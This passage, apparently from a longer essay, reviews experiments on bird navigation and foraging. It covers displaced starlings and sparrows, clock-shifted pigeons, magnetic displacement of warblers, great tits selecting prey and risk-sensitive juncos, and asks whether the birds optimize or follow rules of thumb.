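The juveniles kept flying southwest, which took them from Switzerland to southern France and Spain. The adults ended up northwest of the release site, in the direction of their old winter quarters. There were few adults, but the 95% confidence intervals in the Swiss experiment do not overlap: 231° to 243° for juveniles and 263° to 310° for adults in winter. The intervals overlap in the Spanish experiment, so most of the evidence comes from the Swiss one.

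The adults found in October and November had gone southwest, like the juveniles, so they apparently took up to several weeks to correct their course to the northwest. If Perdeck had stopped collecting rings at the end of November, he might have concluded that adults also fly a fixed course.

Starlings are very sociable, and Perdeck wondered whether his juveniles had simply joined local flocks, but he had no reliable data on where those flocks went. Pot and colleagues found the data in the archives of the Swiss and Catalan bird institutes. Starlings ringed in Switzerland during autumn migration flew at 215° on average, a more southerly course than the 237° of Perdeck's juveniles, and they regularly crossed the Mediterranean to North Africa, which none of the juveniles did. In Spain, the local starlings showed no clear direction and may have stayed all year, while the juveniles moved on to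 the southwest. Juveniles released with adults went the same way as those released without them, so they weren't following the adults either.

This makes it unlikely that the juveniles copied local birds, but the directions alone are weaker evidence than they look. The juveniles in Switzerland differed from the local birds by 22°, but they also differed by 17° from the juveniles released in the Netherlands, whose course they were supposedly continuing. Pot and colleagues suggest that the Dutch birds were following the North Sea coast, which is plausible. None of the juveniles crossed to Africa, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that explanation. The Spanish comparison is limited because it included few local birds.

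The juveniles could also have learned their course from older starlings before Perdeck caught them, and Pot and colleagues leave open whether learning plays a part. Whether they learned it matters a great deal for the genetics of migration but less for the mechanism, because a bird that continues on its course after an aeroplane has carried it to Switzerland is following a fixed course whether it learned or inherited it.

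### When to stop

The juveniles' programme was somewhat flexible. In *An experiment on the ending of autumn migration in starlings*, Perdeck (1964) asked what makes a young bird stop when it has never seen its destination. He chose Barcelona as a release site because the Ebro valley, a favourite wintering place for starlings, begins about 150 km to the southwest, while Switzerland is much less attractive in winter. He compared how many juveniles people found within 300 km of each release site in December and January.

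| Date of capture | Released in the Netherlands | Released in Spain | Released in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–23 October | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| 24 October–8 November | 64% | 100% | 6% |

Most birds caught early in the season flew past the Ebro valley, and some reached the far southwest of Spain. All 13 of the late birds released at Barcelona stayed within 300 km, but late birds released in Switzerland travelled a long way. The late birds came from further east and had already completed most of their journey when Perdeck caught them.

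A slightly longer rule would explain this: "Fly southwest. When your time is nearly up, stop at the first good place, and keep going if there isn't one." The rule makes the bird sensitive to its surroundings, and on a normal migration it should usually bring the bird somewhere suitable. The bird needs no map and never has to compare the valley with other places it might reach.

### Sparrows flown across a continent

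Rings show only where a bird ended up. For *Evidence for a navigational map stretching across the continental U.S*, Thorup, Bisson and colleagues (2007) caught white-crowned sparrows on autumn migration in Washington State, moved them 3,700 km to New Jersey, and followed them after release using radio transmitters and small aircraft. The sparrows' winter quarters, in the southwestern United States and northwestern Mexico, lay west-southwest of New Jersey. Eight adults that travelled more than 25 km headed in an average direction of 252°, and nine juveniles averaged 192°. The team concluded that the adults corrected for the displacement and that the juveniles continued in their innate direction.

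Rabøl (2023), in *Juvenile White-crowned Sparrows compensate for displacement from western to eastern US*, reached the opposite conclusion about the juveniles from the same tracking data. He made two main changes:

- **The normal course:** Thorup and colleagues took it to be due south, 180°. Rabøl argues that the winter quarters lie closer to south-southeast of Washington State, at about 158°, which makes 192° look like a turn to the west.
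- **The wind:** it blew mostly from the west, so a sparrow that didn't allow for it would drift east of where it was aiming. Rabøl calculated the direction the juveniles were aiming for on 15 stretches of their journeys and got an average of 206°.

Together these changes make the juveniles' correction 48°, which is statistically significant. If the normal course was due south, the correction is 26° and only just significant. Eight birds flew the 15 stretches, so treating the stretches as independent also makes the result look more certain than it is.

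Rabøl reports that Thorup's team decided before seeing any results to use only the straight line from the release site to each bird's last position. They wanted to avoid choosing corrections that favoured one hypothesis. That is a good reason to trust their comparison between adults and juveniles, which Rabøl also accepts. But the comparison doesn't show what the juveniles would have done if they hadn't been moved, and the dispute depends on this. Rabøl has shown that the evidence for a fixed course is weaker than it seemed. His evidence for navigation is also weak, because he chose his corrections after seeing the results, and even the corrected course is about 40° short of west-southwest.

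A partial correction could also come from displaced young birds combining their usual compass course with a pull back towards a place they already know. Rabøl attributes this proposal to the German biologist Wolfgang Wiltschko. Such birds would need a map of where they had been, but would not need to inherit any knowledge of their destination.

Adults do not always correct for displacement either. *Experienced migratory songbirds do not display goal-ward orientation after release* (Kishkinev, Heyers and colleagues, 2016) describes white-throated sparrows caught in Ontario in spring and moved 2,200 km west to Saskatchewan. The birds should have turned east to reach their breeding grounds, but most of the groups headed northwest, much as birds released in Ontario did. The sparrows that had not had surgery did this too, so it can't be explained by the operations some of the others had on the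 nerves for smell or a suspected magnetic sense.

The researchers tracked the sparrows' departures with radio towers up to 14 km from the release site. Perdeck's adult starlings would probably have failed a test like that too, since they started out in the wrong direction.

### Finding a goal and choosing one

An adult starling that turns northwest in Switzerland must be using some information about where it is relative to its old winter quarters, because a fixed course can't produce that turn. But the calculation only requires subtracting the bird's position from the goal's, not comparing alternatives. An internal optimizer would also consider other places to spend the winter and how hard they would be to reach.

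The adults at Barcelona could have wintered nearby in the Ebro valley, as the late juveniles did, but the five found in winter more than 50 km away had on average headed west-northwest. They may have judged that familiar winter quarters were worth a flight of about 1,000 km, or they may have followed the rule "go back to where you spent last winter", using a map to do so. According to Rabøl, only about half of Perdeck's displaced adults moved towards their winter quarters. Some of the others may have decided to stay, but they may equally have been lost.

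White-throated sparrows breed across Canada, so one that flew north from Saskatchewan could expect to find suitable habitat. An optimizer might well skip a 2,200 km detour and fly the same way as a bird on a fixed course. To find out whether birds weigh these options, an experimenter would have to vary the habitat quality at the release site and the distance to the old goal, then check whether more birds stay when staying is the better choice. Perdeck's comparison of Spain and Switzerland did part of this for juveniles, but those juveniles had no old winter quarters to return to.

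### Pigeons with the wrong time

An experimenter can also leave the goal where it is and change only the bird's compass. Homing pigeons use the sun to find directions, and because the sun moves, they must allow for the time of day. In a clock-shift experiment, the pigeons live for several days under artificial light that comes on, say, six hours early, which sets their internal clocks ahead by the same amount.

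At nine in the morning, the sun is roughly in the southeast, at 135°. Such a pigeon's clock reads three in the afternoon, when the sun should be in the southwest, at 225°. If its loft is due north, the pigeon flies 135° clockwise from the sun, which would be north at three o'clock, since 225 + 135 = 360. But because the sun is actually at 135°, the same angle takes the pigeon west, to 270°.

The sun appears to circle the sky once every 24 hours, or 15° per hour, so shifting a pigeon's internal clock by six hours should turn its course by about 90°, and a twelve-hour shift should send it in the opposite direction. *New experiments on the effect of clock shifts on homing in pigeons* reports deviations of 90° and 180° for these two shifts.

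However, 15° per hour is only an average, because the sun's compass direction changes faster around noon than in the morning or evening. In *An analysis of clock-shift experiments*, Chappell (1997) therefore used astronomical equations to calculate the expected deflection for most releases. They are equivalent to

tan a = sin H / (cos H × sin L − tan d × cos L)

where a is the angle between the sun and due south, H is 15° times the number of hours from solar noon, L is the latitude of the release site, and d is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead that day. In Oxford at midsummer, the sun moves 136° between nine and three but only 105° between noon and six. The expected deflection for a six-hour shift is then about 120°, the average of the two.

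Chappell analysed 55 releases from four countries, all with six-hour clock shifts. At 21 familiar sites, where the pigeons had flown from before, the average deflection was 67°, compared with an expected 104°. At 34 unfamiliar sites, it was 76°, compared with an expected 115°. In both cases the deflection was only about two-thirds of what it would have been if the pigeons had relied on the sun alone. They also scattered more widely than pigeons whose clocks had not been shifted.

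Something must be turning them back towards the correct course. At familiar sites they could be using landmarks, which look the same whatever time the pigeon thinks it is. At unfamiliar sites Chappell mainly suspects a magnetic compass, which doesn't depend on the time either. *Response to Does familiarity with the release site*, from a later dispute about the same effect, argues against the magnetic explanation. In that team's experiments, adult pigeons at unfamiliar sites seemed to ignore the magnetic compass completely, and it is hard to see why they would use it only in familiar places.

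An average of 67° could mean that every pigeon compromises between the sun and something else, or that some pigeons follow the sun and others ignore it. Tracks of whole flights suggest that a pigeon's deviation depends on both the bird and the release site. Gagliardo (2014), in *Individual strategies and release site features determine the extent of deviation*, found that some pigeons prefer landmarks and others the compass. In *Tracking clock-shifted homing pigeons from familiar release sites*, Bonadona, Holland and colleagues released clock-shifted pigeons at two familiar sites near Pisa. From the site north of the loft, most flew nearly straight, like pigeons with normal clocks. From the site to the south, they turned as expected from the sun compass, and many flew some way in the wrong direction before correcting their course.

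The sun affects where pigeons fly even when they can see their home. In *Homing Pigeons Respond to Time-Compensated Solar Cues*, Armstrong, Wilkinson and colleagues (2013) released pigeons within sight of their loft, 950 metres away. Pigeons with fast clocks flew on average 85 metres to the anticlockwise side of their earlier, normal tracks, and those with slow clocks flew 81 metres to the clockwise side. The two groups were deflected in opposite directions, so the deflection can't have been a general effect of living under strange light.

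The angle between the pigeons' course and the direction of the loft stayed about the same, even over the last 300 metres. If they had chosen a course once and stuck to it, the angle would have grown as they got closer, so they must have been correcting their course repeatedly with the same faulty compass. As long as θ is less than 90°, a bird that always flies at an angle θ to one side of its goal will still reach it, along a curve of length D / cos θ, where D is the starting distance. At 30°, a pigeon starting 950 metres from the loft would fly about 1,100 metres.

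A pigeon can be heading for a goal and still follow a misleading cue. Armstrong and colleagues found that the deflection disappeared on a third flight, after they had shifted the pigeons' internal clocks the other way. The pigeons might have learned to distrust the sun, but they had also had more practice at the site, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Pigeons also develop their own regular routes home, which aren't always the shortest. *Objectively identifying landmark use and predicting flight trajectories of the homing pigeon* describes what happened when experimenters released such birds up to 1.5 km to one side of their routes. The birds flew back to their routes and followed them instead of heading straight for the loft. This looks like a rule for following familiar landmarks, but an optimizer might do the same if it gave more weight to not getting lost than to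 distance.

### Changing the magnetic field around a bird

In a virtual magnetic displacement, the bird stays where it is, and electric coils around its cage produce the magnetic field of another place. Other cues, such as smells and stars, are still those of the real location. If the bird changes course, the magnetic field must be responsible.

When researchers moved reed warblers 1,000 km east from the Baltic coast in spring, the birds changed their heading from northeast to roughly northwest, which would have taken them back towards their breeding grounds. *Migratory Reed Warblers Need Intact Trigeminal Nerves* links this correction to a nerve that may carry magnetic information. According to *Magnetic maps in animal navigation*, reed warblers that stayed on the Baltic coast made the same change when researchers changed only the magnetic field around them to match the eastern site's.

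In *Migratory birds can extract positional information from magnetic inclination and magnetic declination*, Packmor, Kishkinev and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which parts of the magnetic field birds use to tell where they are. Inclination is the angle at which the field lines dip into the ground. Declination is the angle between magnetic north and true north. The researchers caught 21 adult reed warblers in Austria in autumn and tested them in funnel-shaped cages, where scratch marks on the lining show which way a bird is trying to go. They then changed the inclination and declination to match a place in Russia about 2,700 km to the east-northeast, but left the field's strength at its Austrian value.

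Twelve birds showed a clear direction often enough in both conditions. In the normal field they headed south-southeast, averaging 169°, as expected in autumn. In the altered field they averaged 266°, the direction from the Russian site back to Austria. The match is partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 225° to 307°. The birds were always tested in the normal field first, so their direction might have changed as the season went on, but data from three autumns showed no such trend.

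In an earlier experiment, the team changed only the declination, and the birds kept to their normal course. So the warblers don't turn west whenever the declination is too high. Packmor and colleagues suggest that the birds may go by the majority when the three parts of the field disagree, or that field strength may not be part of their map.

As with the ants' missing trail, the warblers' mistake doesn't rule out an optimizer, because an optimizer that trusted the altered field would also go wrong. Packmor and colleagues also point out that they can't distinguish a full map from a rule of thumb based on whether the parts of the field are higher or lower than usual. A bird using such a rule would know roughly which way it had drifted, but not how far. Other species may lack even this ability, since European robins and garden warblers did not respond to a change in declination that affected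 reed warblers.

### Do young birds inherit part of a map?

Those warblers were adults and could have learned how the field changes along their route. Young birds on their first migration have had no chance to learn this. *How do young night migrating passerines use their compasses for orientation* argues that they have compasses but no map. The best evidence for this comes from hand-raised garden warblers. Over the autumn, the caged birds changed direction in the same order as wild ones, even though they stayed in one place.

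But the effects of wind and small errors add up over a long flight. Rabøl estimates that if his robins used only vector navigation, 70% of them would finish within an area of perhaps 1,000 by 800 km, and the rest would finish outside it. Chernetsov and Utvenko think that many young migrants must therefore have some way to check their position, and review several cases in which young birds seem to have done so. Young cuckoos that researchers moved 1,800 km east, from the Baltic coast to Kazan in Russia, returned to their normal migration route. Young whitethroats, garden warblers and willow warblers made up for a displacement of about 1,100 km from Denmark to the Faroe Islands.

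Chernetsov and Utvenko suggest that young birds inherit a set of beacons rather than a detailed map. A beacon is a signal, such as a particular magnetic field, that the bird should meet at a certain point on its journey. In one experiment, young thrush nightingales in Sweden put on more fat when coils reproduced the magnetic field of northern Egypt. They had never been there, but wild nightingales need extra fat at that point to cross the Sahara. In another experiment, garden warblers spent two days in a horizontal field like the one at the magnetic equator. A bird that senses only the dip of the field lines has to fly "towards the equator" before crossing it and "towards the pole" afterwards. Back in the normal field, the warblers headed towards 353°, compared with 169° for untreated birds.

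Not all experiments have reproduced these results. When the nightingale team repeated its experiment, the effect appeared in birds tested in early August but not in those tested two weeks later, all of which put on a lot of fat. Northern wheatears gained less fat when the field changed as it would on their journey, whereas the nightingales had gained more. Marsh warblers and spotted flycatchers did not reverse direction after experiencing a horizontal field. The species may really differ, but many of the original findings come from a single research group, and no other group has repeated them.

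Even if beacons exist, a bird could use them without representing its destination. It could follow a rule of thumb with a magnetic cue, such as "when the field looks like this, eat more." The young cuckoos' return from Kazan is harder to explain with a beacon that only triggers feeding or a change of course at one place on the normal route, but a rule such as "if the signals are those of a place too far east, fly further west" could produce it.

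Moving birds by several different distances would help distinguish that kind of rule from a map. A robin from Åland with a full map should choose a course of about 223° after being carried 500 km east, and about 239° after being carried 2,000 km east. A robin that knew only that it was too far east would turn by the same amount in both cases.

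## Great tits choosing prey from a conveyor belt

A migrating bird can reach its winter quarters without comparing them with other places. A foraging bird has more reason to compare, because it can't look for better food while it eats. Optimal foraging theory, which ecologists began developing in the 1960s, predicts which items a forager should take or leave. In one of its best-known tests, great tits (*Parus major*), which are common woodland songbirds, picked pieces of mealworm from a moving belt. The belt let the experimenters change how often the birds met each kind of food without changing the food itself.

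### When a small meal is worth eating

The test used the prey model, which measures a forager's success by the energy it gains per unit of time over the long run. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, and Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, list the model's assumptions. The forager can't search while it is handling food, which includes eating it. It meets items one at a time and at random, and recognizes each type instantly. It also knows how common each type is, how much energy it gives and how long it takes to handle.

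Suppose there are two types of item, large and small. In each second of searching, the forager meets an average of λ1 large items and λ2 small ones. A large item gives e1 units of energy and takes h1 seconds to handle, and a small one gives e2 and takes h2. If the forager takes every large item and a fraction p of the small ones, each second of searching brings in λ1e1 + pλ2e2 units of energy and adds λ1h1 + pλ2h2 seconds of handling. The long-term rate of gain is therefore

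R = (λ1e1 + pλ2e2) / (1 + λ1h1 + pλ2h2)

A forager that eats only large items has p = 0 and gains energy at the rate R1 = λ1e1 / (1 + λ1h1). Time spent on small items yields energy at the rate e2/h2, which ecologists call their profitability. The overall rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by time. The forager should therefore take every small item if e2/h2 is higher than R1, because each one raises the average, and none if it is lower. The best value of p is thus either 0 or 1, which is known as the zero-one rule.

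The abundance of small items, λ2, affects only how much time the forager would spend on them. It changes how far the average moves, but not whether it goes up or down. So whether a forager should take small items depends on how common the large ones are, and not on how common the small ones are. Setting R1 equal to e2/h2 gives the switching point:

λ1* = e2 / (e1h2 − e2h1)

Suppose a large piece of mealworm gives 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to handle, while a small piece gives 4 units and takes 4 seconds. The switching point is 4 / (40 − 20) = 0.2, or one large piece for every five seconds of searching. The table shows the energy gained per second above and below this rate.

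| Large pieces met per second of searching | Eats large pieces only | Eats both, 0.2 small pieces met per second | Eats both, 1 small piece met per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

In the bottom row, the bird does worse by eating small pieces, and the more of them there are, the worse it does.

### Five birds and a moving belt

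Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, tested these predictions on five captive birds. Large pieces of mealworm were the profitable prey and small pieces the unprofitable prey. The experimenters could vary how often each type came past on a conveyor belt. The belt also kept the birds from using up their food supply, as Křivan (2010) notes in *Evolutionary stability of optimal foraging*.

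When large and small pieces both came past rarely, the birds took them without selecting. When large pieces came past more often, the birds ignored the small ones, however often those appeared. This result excludes some simple rules of thumb. A bird that ate whatever it had seen most of lately would have gone back to small pieces when they became common.

Contrary to one prediction, the birds switched gradually, rather than in a single step, from taking every small piece to taking none. In between, they took some small pieces and left others, which ecologists call a partial preference.

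Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the experiment at four encounter rates, presenting the prey in random order. Some earlier experiments had not randomized the order, which matters because a bird that can tell a large piece is coming next has an extra reason to let a small one pass. The birds took the large prey they met in 95% of cases. When large prey was rarer than the switching point, consumption of small prey was statistically indistinguishable from always attacking in 77% of cases. Above the switching point, consumption of small prey differed from always attacking in 67% of cases.

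The birds became choosier roughly where the model predicted, but none gave up small prey completely. In a third of cases above the switching point, the data did not show that the bird was selective. This result is weaker than the 1977 experiment suggests, although there may simply have been too few observations to detect selectivity in those cases.

### Why the change might be gradual

Stephens points out that the zero-one rule no longer holds once a model allows any variation in an animal's choices. Several kinds of variation would produce a gradual change, and some could occur together in the same bird, but an experimenter could look for their different consequences.

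The birds may sometimes mistake a small piece for a large one, an explanation that Křivan traces partly to work by Rechten and colleagues in 1983. A fixed rate of mistakes isn't enough to explain the gradual change. A bird that took one small piece in ten for a large one, and was otherwise a perfect rate maximizer, would still go from eating all the small pieces to eating 10% of them in a single step. But the step does become a slope if the bird is more certain about some pieces than others. Suppose a piece has probability q of being large. The bird should eat it if

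q × (e1 − R × h1) + (1 − q) × (e2 − R × h2) > 0

Each bracket is the energy in the piece minus what the bird could have gained elsewhere in the time it takes to eat it. With the numbers above, a bird that can gain 1.2 units per second elsewhere should eat any piece with more than a 17% chance of being large. If it can gain 1.5, the threshold rises to 44%. The bird should therefore become gradually stricter as large pieces become more common, much as a reed warbler should become stricter about odd eggs as cuckoos become more common.

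Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, used a model of this kind for prey that is hard to see. It predicts that the chance of attack will vary smoothly between 0 and 1 with the relative frequency of the prey types. If misidentification explains the original result, making the two sizes easier to tell apart should make this change more abrupt. The number of small pieces should also affect the birds' choices, because a doubtful piece is more likely to be small when most pieces are small. The birds in the 2003 experiment rarely passed up large prey, but this is weak evidence against misidentification, because a bird that rightly eats anything with at least a 17% chance of being large will make most of its mistakes by eating small pieces.

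Telling prey apart can also take time. Houston, Krebs and Erichsen (1980), in *Optimal prey choice and discrimination time in the great tit*, added this time to the model and tested it on five great tits, using pieces of mealworm hidden inside bits of straw. Even a short delay can make it better to eat everything. In the bottom row of the table, with 0.2 small pieces per second, a selective bird that spent half a second checking each piece would gain 1.21 units per second, while a bird that ate everything without checking would gain 1.26.

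Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were sampling, spending some time on small pieces to find out how common and how profitable each type was. A bird that never eats small pieces can't discover that they have improved. If the birds were sampling, they should do it most just after conditions change, and less as a long, steady session goes on. Sampling doesn't explain as well why birds leave small pieces when they should take all of them, since ignoring a piece reveals nothing about its value. In 23% of cases below the switching point in the 2003 experiment, birds ate fewer small prey than they would have if they had always attacked.

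Another possibility is that the birds can't estimate the encounter rate precisely. Suppose a bird counts the large pieces it has met in its last 30 seconds of searching, and eats small ones if the count is below six. If pieces arrive at random, it will eat 92% of small pieces when the true rate is 0.1 large pieces per second, 45% when it is 0.2, 12% when it is 0.3 and 2% when it is 0.4. The bird has a sharp threshold, but its diet changes gradually with the true rate because its count varies by chance. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the bird eats more small pieces after a chance gap between large ones, even though the average rate hasn't changed.

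Getty and Krebs found that when prey frequencies changed unpredictably, great tits adjusted in the predicted direction but lagged behind. Their behaviour suited average conditions over a period of hours that extended into the day before. With a memory that long, short runs of luck would hardly matter. In an hour of searching at the switching point, the bird in the example would meet about 720 large pieces, give or take about 4%. If the birds on the belt had equally long memories, their choices probably reflected what they had met in earlier sessions more than bad luck in the current one.

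A wild predator may show partial preferences because it knows only its immediate surroundings. *A mechanistic model for partial preferences* (2000) shows that if a predator knows how much prey is nearby but not in the whole habitat, local variation turns the step into a gradual decline. The predator makes the best choice each time given what it knows, but an observer who averages over the whole habitat sees a partial preference. Birds at a belt should show less of this effect, because the experimenter sets the rate at which food reaches them.

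In 1987, McNamara and Houston argued that errors should be more common where they do less harm. Above the switching point, a bird that eats a small piece loses R1 × h2 − e2 in energy. In the example, this loss is zero at 0.2 large pieces per second, 0.44 units at 0.25, and 1.33 units at 0.4. Natural selection acts only weakly against mistakes close to the switching point, so behaviour should vary most there.

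To test whether a bird's errors depend on how much energy they lose it or come from noisy estimates, an experimenter could double the energy in both sizes of piece without changing how long they take to eat. The switching point would stay the same, because doubling e1 and e2 doubles both the top and the bottom of the formula, but every mistake would lose the bird twice as much energy. A bird that only miscounted large pieces would behave as before, while a bird whose errors depended on the energy lost would switch more abruptly. The sessions would have to be short, since richer food fills the birds up sooner.

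The prey model assumes that items arrive one at a time, but a wild bird may see two at once. If it takes the large one, the small one gets away, and an observer might count this as a rejection. Berec (2000), in *Mixed encounters, limited perception and optimal foraging*, simulated predators that met prey both singly and together. Predators that knew the prey numbers everywhere had partial preferences for both types, but these still changed abruptly. The change was gradual only when predators knew just the local numbers. To test whether simultaneous encounters cause partial preferences, an experimenter can space out the pieces so that the bird never sees two together.

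Averaging over birds can also hide a step. In the example, a bird that needs 5 seconds to eat a small piece should stop taking them at 0.13 large pieces per second, while one that needs 3 seconds should continue until 0.4. If each bird changed in a single step, the average would fall in several smaller steps and could look gradual. Plotting each bird separately would reveal the individual steps. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Berec and colleagues found that no bird ever dropped small prey completely.

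Finally, the birds may have a graded rule: the more often they meet large pieces, the less likely they are to take a small one. If so, the gradual change should remain even in a single experienced bird tested under steady conditions, with pieces that arrive one at a time and are easy to tell apart. This test is difficult because the experimenter has to rule out all the other sources of variation.

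### Diet tests beyond the belt

In the field, even the direction of an effect can be hard to establish. In 1977, the same year as the great tit experiment, John Goss-Custard published a field test on redshanks, wading birds that eat worms on mudflats. Across 16 sites, the birds took fewer small worms where they got more food from large ones, as the prey model predicts. Goss-Custard, Whitt and colleagues (2026) split the 16 weekly averages into 107 daily ones in *Foraging by Common Redshanks Tringa totanus on the Polychaete Worms Hediste diversicolor*.

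Goss-Custard and colleagues first repeated the 1977 analysis and got the same result. When they allowed for season, tide and temperature, the result reversed, and redshanks that got more from large worms also took more small ones. The 1977 test had also treated two species of worm, the ragworm and the catworm, as the same food, but the birds ate less where catworms were more common. Catworms hunt ragworms, and the researchers suspect that ragworms escape by going deeper than a redshank's 4 cm bill can reach. They now call the original test "spuriously successful". Experiments with captive redshanks had nevertheless found that the birds' response to small prey depended on the abundance of large prey. In experiments like those or the one with the conveyor belt, the weather can't determine how often the birds meet each type of prey.

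Foraging models have a mixed record. Stephens reports that he and Krebs found only 11 clear quantitative fits among 125 studies, though about 64% of the studies were not designed to test quantitative predictions. Most studies found that animals prefer the most profitable prey. Even a table compiled by Russell Gray, a critic of the theory, showed support in more than 75% of the relevant studies. The prediction that a prey type's own abundance doesn't matter had mixed results, and researchers consistently rejected the zero-one rule. Biologists disagree about whether such failures count against optimality or only against a particular model's assumptions.

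Green finds it unsurprising that animals prefer the most profitable prey, which was also the prediction researchers tested most often. Stephens relays the ecologist Thomas Schoener's reply that before foraging theory, ecologists mainly argued about whether animals were selective at all. That makes the result worth having, but a simple preference for big items would often produce it too. The effect of λ2 is a much better test because few people would guess it without the model.

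A 2001 review by Sih and Christensen found that the theory did worse for predators of mobile prey. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence and increases predation on unpalatable prey* (2021) gives the review's two explanations. First, researchers often measure handling time from the moment of capture, which leaves out the chase. If each large item in the example took ten seconds to chase, it would give 10 units in 15 seconds, or 0.67 per second, and the small items would be more profitable. Second, a predator's diet may depend more on which prey it can catch than on which it chooses, so a predator that attacked everything it met would still eat mostly slow prey.

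The model can also fail when a forager can find and handle food faster than it can digest it. *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)* describes this problem and says the model applies to animals that spend all their time searching for food and handling it. A bird with a full stomach gains little by saving a few seconds of handling.

### What the shape of the curve can show

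A gradual change reveals little about whether a bird follows a rule of thumb or optimizes, because an optimizer need not switch abruptly. Two imaginary birds show this. The first calculates what it would gain from each small piece, g = e2 − R × h2, where R is the best long-term rate available to it. It then eats the piece with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), so it makes most of its errors when the loss from an error is small. The second bird calculates nothing. It eats a small piece if it hasn't met a large one in the last 3.5 seconds of searching, and otherwise leaves it.

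The table gives the share of small pieces each bird would eat if pieces arrived at random, with 0.2 small pieces per second and the same energies and handling times as before.

| Large pieces met per second of searching | Error-prone optimizer | 3.5-second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 25% |
| 1 | 6% | 3% |

Five birds are too few to tell these curves apart. The second bird's rule is also all-or-nothing, and its curve is smooth only because the gaps between large pieces vary. Both birds would pass the test that Krebs and colleagues considered a success, because neither bird's choices would depend much on how common small pieces were.

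Changing the handling time would distinguish an optimizer from a bird that follows the 3.5-second rule. Suppose a small piece takes 8 seconds to eat instead of 4. When large pieces arrive at 0.1 per second, the optimizer should go from eating 70% of the small pieces to 21%, while the bird with the rule would still eat 70%. The birds would need to get used to the slower food away from the belt, and the test would count only their first choices after returning to it.

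Even a bird that passed this test might not be looking ahead. The crab plover paper states the prey model's rule as accepting an item only if its profitability is at least as high as the long-term rate of intake. A bird could follow this rule from memory, using something close to model-free learning, by comparing a rough value for each kind of food with a running average of its intake rate.

An experimenter could test whether the birds look ahead by teaching them, away from the belt, that a certain light means a run of large pieces is coming. When the light first came on at the belt, a bird that looked ahead should immediately start letting the small pieces go by. A bird that relied on its running average would keep eating them until the large pieces arrived.

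## Starlings choosing between fixed and variable rewards

The prey model that ecologists tested on great tits uses only averages. A bird that followed it would be indifferent between a feeder that always gives three seeds and one that gives either nothing or six seeds with equal chances, as long as both took the same time. Many animals, however, prefer one or the other. Biologists use "risk" to mean variability rather than danger, so they call an animal risk-averse if it prefers the fixed option and risk-prone if it prefers the variable one.

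These preferences have two main kinds of explanation. One is that gambling sometimes helps an animal survive. The other is that the preference is a side effect of how animals remember times and amounts, and that they don't weigh risk at all.

### When a hungry bird should gamble

Whether a bird should gamble depends on how much each extra seed adds to its fitness. Suppose the fixed option gives three seeds, and the variable option gives zero or six with equal probability. If three seeds add 8 units of fitness and six add only 10, because the bird is nearly full, the variable option adds (0 + 10)/2 = 5 on average, less than the fixed option's 8. If three seeds add only 2 units and six add 10, the variable option still adds 5 on average, but the fixed option adds only 2. By Jensen's inequality, the fixed option is better when the curve of fitness against seeds flattens out, and the variable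 option is better when the curve gets steeper.

For a small bird in winter, the curve can be close to a step. The bird can't feed at night, so it needs a certain amount of food by dusk, and a smaller amount is worthless while extra makes little difference. Suppose the bird has time for ten visits to a feeder. Over those visits, the fixed feeder will give it 30 seeds, and the variable feeder will give it 30 on average.

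| Seeds needed by dusk | Chance of surviving, fixed feeder | Chance of surviving, variable feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 100% | 62% |
| 33 | 0% | 38% |

The bird that needs 27 seeds should take the fixed option. The bird that needs 33 will certainly die if it takes the fixed option, so it should take the variable one, even though it will probably still die.

Stephens worked out a general version in 1981. If the food a bird gains follows a normal distribution, its chance of surviving the night is

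P(survive) = Φ((x + gt − N) / σ)

where x is the bird's current reserves, g is its average rate of gain, t is the time left, N is what it needs by dusk, and σ is the standard deviation of its gains. Φ converts the result into a probability. If the bird expects to finish 10 units above what it needs, it has an 84% chance of surviving when σ is 10 and a 69% chance when σ is 20. If it expects to finish 10 units short, its chances are 16% and 31%. This gives the energy budget rule: be risk-averse if you expect to have enough by dusk, and risk-prone if you don't.

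A bird that can switch between the two options during the day does even better. Suppose it has three visits left and needs 12 seeds. It should gamble on the first visit. If it wins, two fixed meals will bring it to exactly 12, and if it loses, it has to gamble on both remaining visits and win each time. Its chance of surviving is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%, compared with 50% if it gambles every time. A bird that starts with a gamble, then gambles again after a win and takes the fixed meal after a loss, survives only 25% of the time.

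Houston and Rosenström (2023) point out in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that an animal following the energy budget rule would never give up the variable option after a loss. Yet rats, monkeys and people often repeat a gamble after a win, and monkeys and people often switch after a loss. This behavior looks more like a rule of thumb than a plan to reach a threshold. It would be stronger evidence if the animals had been close to starving and had already known the odds, because an animal still learning has a good reason to switch after a bad result.

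### Juncos in the cold

Early experiments seemed to confirm the energy budget rule. In 1980, Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, preferred a fixed number of seeds when they could expect to get enough food, and a variable number when they couldn't. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) describes a 1990 experiment in which Caraco's team changed the temperature. The juncos chose between three seeds every time and an even chance of none or six. They preferred the fixed option at 19°C, when an average of three seeds was enough to maintain their weight, and the variable option at 1°C, when it wasn't.

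Cooling the birds is a clever test because it changes what the seeds are worth to them without changing the seeds or the odds, much like outcome revaluation. However, a junco following the rule "take chances when you're cold" would behave the same way. The result therefore suggests that the juncos' behaviour suits their needs, but not that they calculate their chances of surviving the night.

Later experiments mostly failed to find the switch. Alex Kacelnik, an Oxford zoologist, and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species in 1996 and found some signs that energy budgets mattered. When Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the tests again in 2013, only 10 of 35 studies had found the predicted switch in preferences for variable amounts. Houston and Rosenström conclude that the data don't match the rule, but add that the experimenters may sometimes have made the wrong prediction,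 because an animal's behaviour is adapted to a more complicated world than the laboratory.

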